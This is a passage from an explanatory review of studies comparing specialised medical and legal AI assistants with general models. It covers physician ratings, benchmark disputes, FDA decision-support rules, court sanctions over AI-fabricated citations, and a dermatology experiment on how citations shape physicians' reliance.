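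The physicians' ratings are the strongest evidence here. All twelve physicians gave the general models higher average ratings than the clinical tools. They agreed much less about single answers, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.10 to 0.20, where 0 means chance agreement. However, two physicians rarely differed by more than one point, and each system's average is based on about 300 ratings. The average ranking is therefore fairly reliable, but a doctor couldn't use these ratings to decide which of two answers to trust.

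The physicians found no significant difference in harmful content or hallucinations, though with only 100 questions they could easily have missed a rare but dangerous error. UpToDate Expert AI refused to answer 19% of the questions, while OpenEvidence and the general models refused 1% to 3%. It may be better for a reference tool to refuse than to give an answer that its library doesn't support.

OpenEvidence did worst on clarity, at 2.84. If its overall score is a simple average of the four marks, it averaged 3.37 on the other three, so poor presentation explains part of its deficit. In optional comments on low-scoring answers, the physicians also complained of disorganised writing in 13 OpenEvidence answers and at most three from any other system. They noted four factual errors by OpenEvidence, about as many as by GPT-5.2 or Claude. But they also noted 12 omissions of safety-critical information,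 compared with two to four for each general model, and these are clinical failures even when an answer is well written.

### The dispute over the study

Much of the criticism began before publication. The journal's *Peer Review File* shows that the first version included only the two public tests and no physicians. One reviewer objected that OpenAI had made HealthBench, that an OpenAI model had done all the grading and that another OpenAI model had scored near the top. The general models might also have been trained on the public questions and answers. The researchers had entered questions for the clinical tools on a web page but queried the general models through an API, a direct connection for software, which can produce different answers.

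Vishwanath and colleagues responded by adding the real clinical queries, which had never been public, and using three graders instead of one. They said they had used the web pages because the clinical tools had no public API. The reviewer accepted much of this but thought models were still judging themselves, and added, "We are being played by the tech companies." The researchers agreed that readers should treat the physicians' ratings as the main evidence and HealthBench as supplementary. Another reviewer pointed to NOHARM, a safety benchmark on which a specialised medical model had narrowly beaten the best general one.

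After publication, OpenEvidence repeated the complaint about leaked questions and criticized HealthBench for rewarding style. It said one of its answers had scored 20% lower for lacking a particular email header. In *Benchmark bickering*, Kucharski notes that the company had advertised a perfect score on the US licensing exam a year earlier, and asks whether it would have dismissed the exam if its tool had done badly. The objection to leaked exam questions is sound, but it also applies to the company's own score, and not to the hospital's private questions.

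OpenEvidence also alleged "a massive undisclosed conflict of interest", saying that the researchers had asked for an API to power a competing medical AI at their hospital and that "this paper coincidentally appeared" after the company refused. Spichak (2026), in *Generalist Versus Specialist*, reports that OpenEvidence wrote to the journal's editors to demand a retraction and a public apology. UpToDate criticised only the study's methods, citing the small sample, which others couldn't reproduce, and the lack of a rigorous clinical standard for a right answer. Oermann, the senior author, replied that the team stood by the results and had disclosed its relevant interests as the journal and their institution required.

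A hospital that builds its own assistant does have an interest in the outcome, and the paper suggests that health systems develop their own models. But that interest doesn't make the findings wrong, and the physicians who rated the answers didn't know which system had written them. UpToDate's point about reproducibility is harder to answer, because the researchers released the marking scheme and sample questions but not the full set. Spichak's account, dated 31 July, mentions no decision by the journal on the demand for a retraction. The main development by then was a second study that found the opposite result.

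### A second study with the opposite result

*Expert Evaluation of Clinical AI Tools on Real Point-of-Care Clinical Queries* (Feng, Patel and colleagues, 2026) used 620 questions that physicians had asked OpenEvidence in one week of June 2026. A language model reworded the questions slightly to protect privacy. The researchers then showed 149 physicians pairs of identically formatted answers to questions from each physician's own specialty and asked which was better. The answers came from OpenEvidence, GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, and the general-purpose models again had web search.

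Feng and colleagues report a *win difference*, the percentage of comparisons a system won minus the percentage it lost. On accuracy, OpenEvidence scored +24.7, Claude −1.5, Gemini −2.1 and GPT-5.5 −21.1. One group of physicians saw only the text of the answers and another group also saw the references. OpenEvidence led in both:

| What the physicians compared | OpenEvidence, text only | OpenEvidence, with references |
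|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | +24.7 | +35.7 |
| Clinical utility | +29.6 | +46.2 |
| Completeness | +30.9 | +51.6 |
| Quality of sources | +38.8 | +59.3 |
| Ease of verification | +26.2 | +59.7 |

The first column shows that the text-only group preferred OpenEvidence's sources by a wide margin, even though they did not see the list of references. Some answers name a guideline in the text, but the physicians must also have been judging how authoritative the writing sounded. OpenEvidence's lead on accuracy was 11 points larger in the group that saw references. This difference could be due to chance, or the references may have revealed which system wrote the answer. References may also make a claim seem more likely to be true, which a later experiment with dermatology cases tests directly.

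The two studies may disagree partly because their questions favored different tools. NYU's questions came from clinicians who had chosen to ask a GPT model, and Feng's from clinicians who had chosen OpenEvidence. This can't explain the whole disagreement, because Feng and colleagues also used 187 questions from HealthBench, and OpenEvidence led there too, by 14.1 points on accuracy. In the *Nature Medicine* study, it had trailed every general model on HealthBench by at least 14 points.

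The grading method is a more likely cause. Language models had graded the earlier HealthBench answers against fixed criteria, while Feng's specialists compared two answers using their own judgment. When Feng and colleagues gave the same pairs to language models, the models mostly agreed with the physicians on which system was best, but not on the order of the rest. GPT-5.5 notably favored its own answers, and its rankings correlated slightly negatively with the physicians' (−0.20).

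The presentation of the answers may also have affected the results. Feng and colleagues obtained OpenEvidence's answers through an API to avoid the formatting faults and cut-off text that can come from copying out of a web page. The NYU team had no API access. Cleaner text would help most on clarity, where OpenEvidence had done worst. Feng and colleagues also tested a newer version.

OpenEvidence staff helped plan this study's data collection, emailed the survey and paid the physicians. Of the 12,000 physicians they contacted, 1.2% completed it. Patel and Jena also co-wrote the *JAMA* study with company employees. However, none of the Feng study's authors works for OpenEvidence, Feng analysed the data without knowing which system was which, and the team released all the questions, answers and ratings. Physicians without an OpenEvidence account also preferred its answers, by 22.6 points on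 accuracy, compared with 33.8 among account holders. Familiarity therefore explains at most part of the lead, but a survey with such a low response rate may still have attracted people who like such tools.

Together, the studies don't establish that either kind of system gives better medical answers in general, or that specialisation adds nothing to a clinical assistant's accuracy.

### Do these tests measure what a search tool is for?

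Adam Rodman, a physician who directs AI programmes at a Boston research centre, told Spichak that he uses OpenEvidence for simple lookups, such as a drug dose, and a general model for difficult cases. MedQA is more like a difficult case than a lookup. Each question describes a patient and offers a fixed set of answers, one of which is right. A doctor looking up a dose needs the tool to find the right source, report it accurately and make the answer quick to check. A general model that has learned the textbook material can do well on MedQA without doing any of these things.

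A direct test would involve opening the source cited for each claim, checking whether it supports the claim for that patient, and looking for important evidence that the tool missed. Neither study did this. Vishwanath and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't assess the quality of citations or the speed of the answers. Feng and colleagues asked physicians which answer had better sources and was easier to verify, but the median physician took 127 seconds to read two answers, make five judgments and submit the comparison, which left little time to open articles. According to the French commentary, the editorial that accompanied the *JAMA* study warned that a reference doesn't guarantee that the evidence has been interpreted correctly or applied correctly to the patient.

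Experts also disagree about whether testing a system's answers is enough. Marzyeh Ghassemi, a researcher at MIT, told Spichak that there isn't sufficient evidence that any of these systems improves patients' outcomes. Rodman thinks a reference work shouldn't have to meet that standard, since nobody expects proof that a textbook improves outcomes. His comparison is reasonable when a clinician looks up a drug dose, but it is weaker when the service recommends a treatment for a described patient, because the clinician then has to judge the recommendation as well as the facts.

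### The US rule on decision-support software

American law largely leaves that judgment to the clinician. Software that helps diagnose or treat disease can count as a medical device, which the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates. The 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 exempts decision-support software that meets four conditions:

1. It doesn't analyse medical images or signals, such as a scan or a heart tracing.
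2. It displays or analyses medical information, such as patient records, studies or guidelines.
3. It supports or makes recommendations to a health professional, as opposed to a patient.
4. It lets the professional independently review the basis of each recommendation, so that its maker doesn't intend the professional to rely primarily on it.

A service that answers clinicians' questions with references to the literature fits this description closely, but the fourth condition is difficult to meet. The FDA's guidance recommends that developers explain in plain language how the software works, what data it uses and how they validated it. A clinician can see from the references where a statement came from, but not why the software chose that article over another. OpenEvidence has not disclosed its base model or training, so users can review the sources much more easily than they can review how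 the software selected them.

In January 2026 the FDA relaxed its reading of the rule in revised guidance. The 2022 version had generally excluded software from the exemption if it gave a single specific recommendation instead of a list of options. The agency now doesn't intend to enforce the device requirements against such software if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other conditions. The requirement for independent review remains because it is in the statute, which guidance can't change. But a single recommendation doesn't prompt clinicians to compare options the way a list does.

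The exemption assumes that a clinician who can review the basis of a recommendation will have the time and knowledge to do it well, and will bother. Software qualifies on the basis of what it makes possible and what its maker intends. The developer doesn't have to show that clinicians review anything, or that they have the time and knowledge to do so, so a product that displays references can qualify even if nobody opens them. The FDA has recognised the problem of time and treats software for urgent decisions as outside the exemption, because a clinician in an emergency can't stop to review the reasoning. The *JAMA* figures suggest that knowledge is a problem too. A neurologist can review the basis of advice about epilepsy far more effectively than a cardiologist can, but the rule doesn't distinguish between health professionals by specialty.

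Evidence from practice gives some reason to doubt the assumption. Kucharski describes a study of another language-model assistant that covered almost 1,500 patient visits in Kenyan primary-care clinics. The assistant's recommendations matched local guidelines in 99% of cases. Clinicians ignored just over 60% of its suggestions for changing their notes, but when they acted on one, they were more likely to adopt a harmful suggestion than a beneficial one. The study concerned a different product and health system, and trials that deliberately plant wrong advice, such as those in Lahore, can isolate the effect better. Still, a clinician who rejects most of an assistant's suggestions can accept the wrong ones, and the FDA's rule provides no way to detect this.

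## Legal research assistants and false citations in court

The FDA's exemption depends on clinicians being able to check an assistant's sources but doesn't require them to do so, whereas American lawyers have to check. Under Rule 11 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, a lawyer who files a brief certifies that, after a reasonable inquiry, they believe existing law supports its arguments. A lawyer who skips the inquiry can face sanctions, and the court may then demand sworn statements about who did what. Law therefore has a public record of how wrong answers got past professionals, which medicine rarely has.

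### How the products work and what their makers promised

LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters, which owns Westlaw, have long dominated legal research in the United States. Both now sell assistants that use retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) to answer lawyers' questions from the companies' databases, with links to the cases and statutes. Lexis+ AI draws on LexisNexis's full collection of cases, statutes and commentary. Westlaw's AI-Assisted Research also uses KeyCite, which flags cases that later courts have rejected. Ask Practical Law AI, another Thomson Reuters product, searches only practical guides written by the company's lawyers.

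LexisNexis advertised "100% hallucination-free linked legal citations", as quoted by the legal research journal LLRX in *“Hallucinations” by West & Lexis AI?* (2026). A Thomson Reuters executive said that retrieval reduced hallucinations "to nearly zero". In *Hallucination-Free?*, Magesh, Surani and colleagues (2025) point out that the LexisNexis claim is true only in the very narrow sense that each link leads to a real document. An assistant could meet that standard by citing *Brown v. Board of Education*, the school segregation case, in every answer, even when the case is irrelevant.

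Retrieval is harder in law than in many other fields because a passage can match the words of a question and still be the wrong authority. It may come from another state, or a later court may have overruled it. When the researchers asked Lexis+ AI about notable opinions by a fictional judge, Luther A. Wilgarten, it named *Luther v. Locke*, a real case that another judge had decided, presumably because the search had matched the name "Luther".

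Warning markers don't solve this problem, because a case that is still valid can describe one that has been overturned. *Hallucination-Free?* (2024), the study's preprint, describes a trial query that it leaves out of its counts. Lexis+ AI answered the query with a constitutional test for abortion laws that the Supreme Court had abandoned in 2022. The answer cited a case that no court had overturned, but it relied on that case's description of an older case that the Supreme Court had overturned.

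### The Stanford study

Magesh and colleagues, most of them at Stanford, wrote or collected 202 questions. They registered the questions publicly before the test so they couldn't choose them after seeing which ones the products got wrong. Eighty were general research questions, some from bar exam practice, and 70 concerned law that varies by jurisdiction or had changed. Another 30 asked for simple facts, such as who wrote an opinion. The last 22 contained a false premise, including one that asked for a case showing that a pedestrian can be charged with theft for absorbing sunlight that would have fallen on solar panels.

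The researchers graded every answer by hand. They first decided whether it was correct and then, if it was, whether the cited sources supported it. Their own example is the question of whether the US Constitution protects a right to same-sex marriage:

| Answer | Label | Counted as |
|---|---|---|
| Yes, citing *Obergefell v. Hodges*, which established the right | correct, grounded | accurate |
| Yes, citing *Miranda v. Arizona*, a case about police questioning | correct, misgrounded | hallucinated |
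| Yes, with no citation | correct, ungrounded | incomplete |
| A refusal to answer | refusal | incomplete |
| No | incorrect | hallucinated |

A further grader marked 48 of the answers independently and agreed with the original verdict on 85.4% of them. The products gave these results in spring 2024:

| Product | Accurate | Incomplete | Hallucinated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lexis+ AI | 65% | 18% | 17% |
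| Westlaw AI-Assisted Research | 42% | 25% | 33% |
| Ask Practical Law AI | 19% | 62% | over 1 in 6 |

GPT-4 hallucinated on 43% of the questions, according to LLRX's *What the Science Says About Hallucinations in Legal Research*. Comparing the legal products with GPT-4 makes them look better, because GPT-4 had no search tool and was instructed not to hedge unless absolutely necessary. Counting incomplete answers as harmless also makes a product that often fails to answer look better. Excluding incomplete answers, Westlaw's assistant hallucinated in 44% of its answers and Ask Practical Law AI in nearly half. Westlaw's answers were also the longest, at 350 words on average, which gave each one more chances to contain a false statement.

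Thomson Reuters replied that its internal tests had found a lower rate, but it didn't publish them. LexisNexis released a new version of its assistant soon after the tests that produced the percentages, which are therefore out of date. But the type of error they include has since appeared in court.

### A real case cited for the opposite of its ruling

One of Westlaw's answers concerned how much a borrower convicted of loan fraud must repay. The borrower owes what the lender lost, minus the value of any lost property the lender gets back. The assistant stated that the Supreme Court held in *Robers v. United States* that a house counts as returned property if it secured the loan and the lender has taken it. *Robers* is a real 2014 decision on this point, but the Court held the opposite, because the property the bank lost was the money it had lent, not the house.

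A lawyer can expose an invented case by searching a database for its citation and finding nothing. The same search finds *Robers*, a real case whose name, court and subject the assistant gave correctly. To catch the error, the lawyer has to read the opinion, separate what the court decided from what it only discussed, and compare the decision with the assistant's sentence. For this reason, Magesh and colleagues consider such errors potentially more dangerous than invented cases.

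A model can easily present a rejected argument or law as valid, because court opinions describe at length the arguments and laws they go on to reject. Lexis+ AI reported that Missouri had made it a crime to camp on state land without permission, and cited the case in which the Missouri Supreme Court struck that law down. The opinion described the law, but the assistant left out the ruling.

### Newer tests, and whether general models have caught up

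In July 2025, Vals AI, a company that evaluates AI systems, tested newer products for its *VLAIR* (2025). Law firms contributed 200 research questions, and lawyers and law librarians graded the answers without knowing who or what had written them. Three legal products, Alexi, Counsel Stack and Midpage, averaged 80% for accuracy, the same as ChatGPT with web search, but scored six points higher than ChatGPT for citing valid and relevant sources. Lawyers working without AI scored 69% overall, compared with 74% to 78% for the four products, although Vals AI thinks the lawyers lost marks partly for writing shorter answers.

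On this evidence, a general model with web search had caught up with the legal products in accuracy but not in sources. The evidence in medicine is less clear, since general models beat OpenEvidence in one study and lost to it in another. The Vals legal comparison, however, did not include the products that Stanford tested, and Legal IT Insider's *Vals AI’s benchmarking report for legal research is out* notes that all the market leaders were absent. Companies could withdraw before publication, and at least one major vendor took part and then kept its results private, according to Artificial Lawyer's *Vals Legal AI Research Eval* (2025). Companies with poor scores have more reason to withdraw, so the published average probably overstates how well legal products perform overall.

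Another Stanford team tested the market leaders on a harder task, comparing the laws of all 50 states. *Benchmarking Legal RAG* (Afane, Hariri and colleagues, 2026) used 1,647 yes-or-no questions about unemployment insurance, with answers from a survey that takes government lawyers over six months to compile. Lexis+ AI answered 64% correctly and Westlaw's survey tool 58%, while an ordinary retrieval system in earlier research had scored 66%.

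Westlaw's tool found 91% of the laws that existed, but half of its "yes" answers were wrong. Lexis+ AI found only 29% of the laws, though a smaller share of its "yes" answers, 31%, were wrong. A lawyer can catch a false "yes" by opening the cited statute, but an omission is much harder to catch because there is no citation to open.

Westlaw's tool accepted only 300 characters per question, so the researchers had to leave out most of the background they gave the other systems. The government's survey also had gaps. Correcting for these raised the score of STARA, a research system that some of the researchers had helped build, from 83% to 92%. The researchers didn't make the same correction for the commercial products, so those products' true scores are uncertain.

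Both of these tests score each answer as a whole. Das, Abualhaija and Bianculli (2026), in *How Much Do Legal RAG Systems Still Hallucinate?*, assessed individual claims in the answers of eight systems built for research. The best, which used GPT-5, had at least one unsupported claim in 20.1% of its answers about the GDPR, the European Union's data protection law. The share of its claims that were unsupported was much lower, at 1.5%, because an average answer contained about 18 claims.

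A spot check can easily miss errors this sparse. If one claim in 18 is false and a lawyer checks three at random, the chance of finding it is one in six. The exact rates need some caution, however, because two of the counts that Das and colleagues report are inconsistent. The stricter count includes only claims that the evidence contradicts, so it should not be higher than the broader count, which should include those claims too. But for questions about a national civil code, the stricter count is 16.6% of the same system's answers and the broader count is 8.3%.

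General models still make many mistakes on legal questions. In October 2026, Claude Fable 5.1 had the highest score, 75.4%, on Vals AI's *Immigration Bench*, a set of 262 expert-written questions about US immigration law. That ranking covers only general models and uses different questions from the 2025 comparison, so it can't show whether general models have overtaken the legal products.

### *Lacey v. State Farm*

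In 2025, two law firms, Ellis George and K&L Gates, represented Jacquelyn Lacey in a lawsuit against her insurer, State Farm. The sanctions order (U.S. District Court for the Central District of California, 2025) includes sworn statements that show how false citations passed from one lawyer to the next.

On 7 April, Michael Wilner, a retired magistrate judge whom the court had appointed to handle a dispute over confidential documents, asked for a further brief, due a week later. Trent Copeland of Ellis George used AI tools to prepare an outline with case citations and emailed it to K&L Gates without mentioning AI. An associate there wrote the brief. He used Westlaw to verify the cases he had found himself, but not those in the outline. He had once worked at Ellis George and believed someone there had already checked them.

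A K&L Gates partner read the draft on a Saturday and commented on its argument. He "presumed, but did not specifically confirm" that someone would check the citations before filing. Ellis George then finalised and filed the brief. Apparently nobody at either firm had checked the outline's citations.

Wilner found the cited authorities persuasive enough to look them up. One case didn't seem to exist, and a long quotation attributed to another wasn't in the opinion. He emailed the lawyers at about 4 p.m. By 6 p.m. they had replaced those two citations and resubmitted the brief with about half a dozen other AI errors still in it. The partner later said he had been confident that the problem was most likely limited to the two citations Wilner had found.

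About nine of the 27 citations were wrong in some way, and at least two of the cases didn't exist. Wilner threw out the briefs, denied Lacey the requested documents, and ordered the firms to pay $31,100. He described the second filing as perhaps the most egregious failure, since the lawyers had been warned by then.

Copeland's declaration, quoted in the ABA Journal, names CoCounsel, Westlaw Precision and Google Gemini as the tools used. The first two are specialist products from Thomson Reuters and Gemini is a general model, so the case isn't evidence against either kind unless we know which tool produced the false citations. K&L Gates had blocked lawyers without training from using CoCounsel, and neither of its two lawyers on the case had access. That policy did not cover an outline that another firm sent them by email.

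The false quotations were also plausible. When the lawyers rechecked the brief, they found that several quotations stated the law correctly, although the words did not appear in the cited opinions. An experienced lawyer who read the brief only to see whether it made sense would have had little reason to question them.

### *United States v. Farris*

In the Sixth Circuit's *United States v. Farris* (2026), the court-appointed lawyer Steven Howe was appealing his client's sentence, which the trial judge had increased because of the client's leading role in drug trafficking. Howe had an employee upload case documents to Westlaw's CoCounsel, a specialist product, which drafted the brief. He then spent six hours working on the draft.

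The judges first became suspicious because the file was named "CoCounsel Skill Results". They then found three quotations that didn't appear in the cited sources, although all the sources were real. The brief also claimed that the court had reversed a similar increase in *United States v. Washington*, when the court had upheld it. This is the same kind of error as the one about *Robers*, but it came from a newer product. Howe's office acquired CoCounsel in August 2025, more than a year after the Stanford tests.

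Howe admitted that he had not verified the draft properly. He said he was unfamiliar with the program and had never used it this way for an appeal. The court removed him from the case, refused to pay him for the appeal and referred him for possible discipline. Citing the Stanford study, it told lawyers to learn how their tools can fail, "even when new tools are sponsored by trusted legal technology providers".

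### What the count of court cases leaves out

Damien Charlotin, a legal researcher, keeps a public database of court decisions about false citations generated by AI. Published totals have grown quickly. Vals AI counted more than 370 cases involving legal practitioners in October 2025. By February 2026, LLRX put the total at nearly 1,000, including cases involving people who represented themselves. In August 2026, a law firm defending State Farm admitted that its own motions cited nonexistent cases (Capriel, 2026, *State Farm Attys Admit Filing Motions Full Of AI Hallucinations*).

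These totals can't give an error rate, because nobody counts the filings that lawyers prepared with AI and got right. A thousand cases would be alarming among ten thousand AI-assisted filings, but much less so among ten million. The totals also include only errors that someone noticed, and an opposing lawyer will notice a case that doesn't exist sooner than a real case whose holding is misstated.

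That bias affects comparisons between products. Afane and colleagues report that most of the known incidents involved consumer chatbots rather than legal research platforms. The platforms may well be safer, but the difference could also arise because people who represent themselves are more likely to use a free chatbot, and because errors from a platform that links to real documents will tend to be harder to notice.

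### A trial with law students

An experiment can provide the comparison that court records lack. In *AI-Powered Lawyering*, a randomised trial that LLRX summarises, Schwarcz and colleagues (2025) studied 127 law students who completed legal tasks with Vincent AI, a legal product with retrieval; with o1-preview, an OpenAI reasoning model without retrieval; or without AI.

Both tools made the students in this trial much more productive. Using o1-preview also improved their analysis but introduced hallucinations into their work. Work done with Vincent AI, the specialist product, contained hallucinations at about the same rate as work done without AI.

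The Stanford and Vals tests measured only the software's answers, whereas this trial measured the work that people handed in, which matters more to a client. But the trial can't show why Vincent AI did better. The students may have received few false statements from it, or they may have received many and caught them because the links made checking easy. Only the second explanation would be evidence of appropriate reliance. The tools also differed in more than retrieval, so the trial doesn't isolate the effect of retrieval. And students whose work is being assessed may check more carefully than a lawyer with other cases waiting.

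### A rushed lawyer or a trusted label?

A lawyer may leave a citation unchecked for lack of time, or because a product built for lawyers seems reliable enough not to need checking. Vendors encourage that trust. Thomson Reuters now markets what it calls "Fiduciary-Grade AI", according to Ju's *Redline comparison for AI legal research at small US law firms*. A fiduciary has a legal duty to put another person's interests first, so the label suggests that the product deserves the trust given to a professional adviser.

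The two court records offer limited support for either explanation. The lawyers in *Lacey* were in a hurry, with a week to write the brief and about two hours to correct it, but the associate verified the cases he had found under the same deadline. He skipped the others because he trusted the firm that sent them. He didn't know that any software was involved, so his trust didn't come from a product's label.

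Howe doesn't seem to have been short of time either. He spent six hours on the draft and could probably have opened the cases it cited in less time. He may have trusted CoCounsel because it came from Westlaw, but the opinion records only that he didn't know the program and didn't check its work adequately.

An experiment could separate these causes. Researchers could give practising lawyers the same brief with planted errors and tell each lawyer that it came from Westlaw, a general chatbot or a colleague. In each of these three groups, half the lawyers would have an hour to review the brief and the other half would have a whole afternoon. The researchers would record which citations each lawyer opened and which errors they found, because a lawyer who opens a case such as *Robers* and misreads it needs different help from one who never opens it.

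## A dermatology experiment: how citations change what doctors accept

Lawyers and doctors treat the link to a source as the main protection against a wrong answer, even though they can misread the cited case or guideline. The FDA's exemption for decision-support software also partly depends on that link. In August 2026, Chanda and colleagues at the German Cancer Research Center in Heidelberg reported an experiment on how physicians use such references. They gave 46 physicians dermatology questions along with a retrieval assistant's answers and the passages it cited, and recorded which answers the physicians changed.

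### How CORA searches

The assistant is called CORA, short for Citation-Oriented Retrieval Assistant. Its library holds 72 European guidelines on skin conditions, a standard textbook, and 7,936 case reports published between 2004 and 2024. The researchers added the case reports because guidelines and textbooks cover rare diseases thinly.

CORA uses one language model to run the search and another to write the answer. For each question it goes through these steps:

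1. The search model decides which parts of the library to use and whether to split the question into two or three narrower ones.
2. The software retrieves the 50 passages whose embeddings are closest to the query.
3. The search model judges whether these passages are sufficient. If they aren't, it states what is missing, rewrites the query and searches again, up to a limit of three rounds.
4. The software pools the passages from all rounds, removes duplicates, and uses a ranking model to choose the best ten.
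5. The answering model writes its answer from those ten passages and lists the ones it used.

The check in the third step covers only the search. No later step compares the finished answer with the passages, so the answering model can draw a wrong conclusion from good sources and still cite them. CORA also answers after the third round even if the search model still rates the passages as insufficient.

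### What retrieval added to the models

Chanda and colleagues tested five general models with and without CORA. They used 4,855 multiple-choice questions, mostly from medical exams, and 998 open questions based on case reports that first became public in 2025 or later. None of the models could have seen those reports in training. To ensure this, the researchers checked when each text first became available, including as a preprint, and dropped 96 of 1,372 reports because they had appeared too early.

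Every model did about as well or better on the exam questions with CORA as without it. The gains on the new case reports were larger and went mainly to the weaker models. Google's Gemma 3 gained 22.7 percentage points, while GPT-5 gained only 3.4. Stronger models have presumably stored more dermatology already, so the library adds less. CORA's library ends in 2024 and doesn't contain the new reports, so the help came from older reports of similar cases.

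These comparisons show what retrieval can do only for questions on which the search found enough material. Doctors will also see patients for whom the library has nothing useful.

The experiment on physicians used Llama-4 Scout as the answering model. This model, from Meta, had done best among the open models on the exam questions. A hospital can run an open model on its own computers, which keeps patient data in the building and prevents the model from changing without notice.

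### Forty-six physicians, 736 decisions

The participants were licensed physicians whose work includes assessing skin conditions. Each answered 16 multiple-choice questions, making 736 decisions in all. For each question, the physician first chose an answer without help. CORA's answer and its cited passages then appeared, and the physician had to rate each passage as supporting or not supporting that answer before keeping or changing the original choice.

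The researchers hid the names of the guidelines and the textbook so that physicians would judge the text and not the source's reputation. Software highlighted the sentences relevant to the question, without being given the answer CORA had chosen. The invitation didn't mention that some of CORA's answers would be wrong.

Accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. Four counts produce both figures:

| | Right after advice | Wrong after advice | Total |
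|---|---|---|---|
| Right before advice | 498 | 23 | 521 |
| Wrong before advice | 110 | 105 | 215 |
| Total | 608 | 128 | 736 |

Before the advice, 521 of 736 answers (70.8%) were right. Afterward, 608 (82.6%) were right. The net gain of 87 consists of 110 corrected mistakes minus 23 right answers that physicians changed to wrong ones, so a hospital that looked only at the two percentages would miss the 23 new errors.

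### RAIR and RSR, worked through

The four counts don't show whether CORA's advice was right, which both reliance measures require. Relative AI reliance (RAIR) starts from the cases where the physician was wrong and CORA right. There were 171, and the physician switched to the right answer in 110 of them:

$$\text{RAIR} = \frac{110}{171} = 64.3\%$$

Relative self-reliance (RSR) starts from the cases where the physician was right and CORA wrong. There were 48, and the physician kept the right answer in 31:

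$$\text{RSR} = \frac{31}{48} = 64.6\%$$

In the other 17 cases, the physician gave up a right answer after wrong advice. Physicians gave up 23 right answers in total. RSR includes every case where wrong advice followed a right first answer, so the other six must be cases where the physician and CORA were both right and the physician changed the answer anyway. The two measures from Schemmer and colleagues leave out such cases. A physician may have found the cited passages unconvincing and started to doubt a right answer, or may have clicked the wrong option.

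The same subtraction fills in the rest of the table:

| First answer | Advice | Final answer | Decisions | Counted in |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| right | right | right | 467 | neither |
| right | right | wrong | 6 | neither |
| right | wrong | right | 31 | RSR |
| right | wrong | wrong | 17 | RSR |
| wrong | right | right | 110 | RAIR |
| wrong | right | wrong | 61 | RAIR |
| wrong | wrong | right | 0 | neither |
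| wrong | wrong | wrong | 44 | neither |

CORA gave wrong advice 92 times, an average of two per physician. In 44 of those cases, the physician was already wrong and did not go on to find the right answer.

Although RAIR and RSR were almost equal, under-reliance did more harm than over-reliance because CORA was right so often. Physicians got 61 answers wrong by ignoring good advice and 17 by following bad advice. CORA's own answers were right in 644 of the 736 decisions (87.5%), so a physician who accepted every answer would on average have outperformed the physicians who used their judgment. Physicians and CORA together therefore failed the stricter test that Schemmer and colleagues propose, which requires the pair to outperform either member alone.

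*Knowing About Knowing* (2023), another study of reliance, also reports accuracy on disagreements alone. In this experiment, either the physician or CORA was right in 219 disagreements. The physicians' final answers were right in 141 of these, or 64%. They would have scored 22% by always keeping their own answer and 78% by always taking CORA's.

These results mean that warning physicians to be more sceptical could easily have lowered their scores in this experiment. They are not a reason to tell doctors to accept all of an assistant's advice. An assistant's accuracy on exam questions is a poor guide to its accuracy on the next patient, and a doctor who stops judging the advice won't notice when it gets worse.

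### When the citations looked supportive

Chanda and colleagues then divided the disagreements by whether the physician had judged that the citations supported CORA's answer. The published percentages correspond to these counts:

| | Citations judged supportive | Citations judged unsupportive |
|---|---|---|
| Physician wrong, CORA right: switched to CORA's answer | 93 of 121 (76.9%) | 17 of 50 (34.0%) |
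| Physician right, CORA wrong: kept own answer | 8 of 23 (34.8%) | 23 of 25 (92.0%) |

Physicians were more than twice as likely to take good advice when the citations seemed to support it. When the citations seemed to support bad advice, most physicians dropped a right answer. In total, they gave up 17 right answers after wrong advice, and in 15 of those cases the citations seemed to support it.

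Citation support was only a moderate sign that CORA was right. In these disagreements, physicians saw support for 71% of CORA's right answers but also for 48% of its wrong ones. When they saw no support, CORA was still right in 50 cases and the physician in 25. Physicians therefore gave the citations too much weight, abandoning their own right answers when the sources looked good and rejecting CORA's right advice when the sources looked poor.

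A cited passage can look supportive without settling the question. In an invented example, an exam question asks which treatment to try first for mild acne, the assistant picks an oral antibiotic, and it cites a passage reporting that the antibiotic works against acne. The passage concerns the right disease and drug and may be entirely accurate, but it doesn't establish which treatment to try first. A reader checking for an obvious mismatch won't find one. Lawyers faced the same difficulty with the misreported *Robers* decision, because the case was real and on the right subject.

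Such citations are common outside medicine too. *Verified Misguidance* (2026), a study of assistants that search the web, classifies 30.6% of their citations as distorting the source and 27.1% as coming from sources unsuitable for the subject. A closed library of guidelines and textbooks, like CORA's, should largely keep out unsuitable sources, but the model can still misreport a suitable one.

### How far to trust the split

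The large gap between 34.8% and 92.0% may partly reflect how confident the physicians were to begin with, because citation support wasn't randomised. Each physician judged it after seeing CORA's answer. A physician who was sure of the right answer would probably have rated the passages as unsupportive, because they seemed to back something she knew was false, and kept her answer whatever they contained. One who was guessing would have found the same passages more persuasive. The experiment can't separate the effect of this initial confidence from the effect of the citations.

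The groups are also small, and the decisions weren't independent, because several physicians answered the same questions. One tricky question with a misleading passage could account for several of the 15 lost answers. The researchers' own intervals come from resampling physicians, which allows for repeated decisions by the same physician but not for repeated questions. If all the decisions were independent, a 95% confidence interval would run from about 16% to 57% for the 23 cases with apparent support and from 74% to 99% for the 25 without. Those intervals don't overlap, so chance alone would be unlikely to explain the difference, but its size would still be very uncertain.

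The rise in overall accuracy may not be entirely due to CORA, because every physician answered twice and no comparison group did so without it. Some people correct a mistake just by looking at a question again. The table provides weak evidence that this was uncommon, since physicians corrected none of their 44 wrong answers when CORA was also wrong. But those questions were probably harder, and the wrong advice may have discouraged physicians from reconsidering. There was also no group with a textbook or search engine, so it isn't known how much of the gain ordinary reference works could have produced.

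Finally, the questions came from exams. An exam question contains all the relevant facts, while a patient may leave out the important symptom. It also has one accepted answer, which can be doubtful. About 70% of the multiple-choice collection came from MedMCQA, a set of Indian medical entrance-exam questions, and CORA answered them from European guidelines and a textbook. A current guideline may disagree with an older answer key, so Chanda and colleagues go too far when they argue that no source could truly have supported a wrong answer. Where the two disagree, a physician who followed the citation was marked wrong for a reasonable decision. A few such questions would be enough to change the result for a group of 23.

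### What happened when researchers randomised the citations

Experiments that control who sees citations can better test cause and effect, though most of their participants have been lay people. In *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers*, Ding, Facciani and colleagues (2025) had 303 people ask a chatbot ten questions of their own and rate how much they trusted each answer. Some participants saw no citations, some saw one and some saw five. For part of the group, the citations were web pages picked at random from other people's questions.

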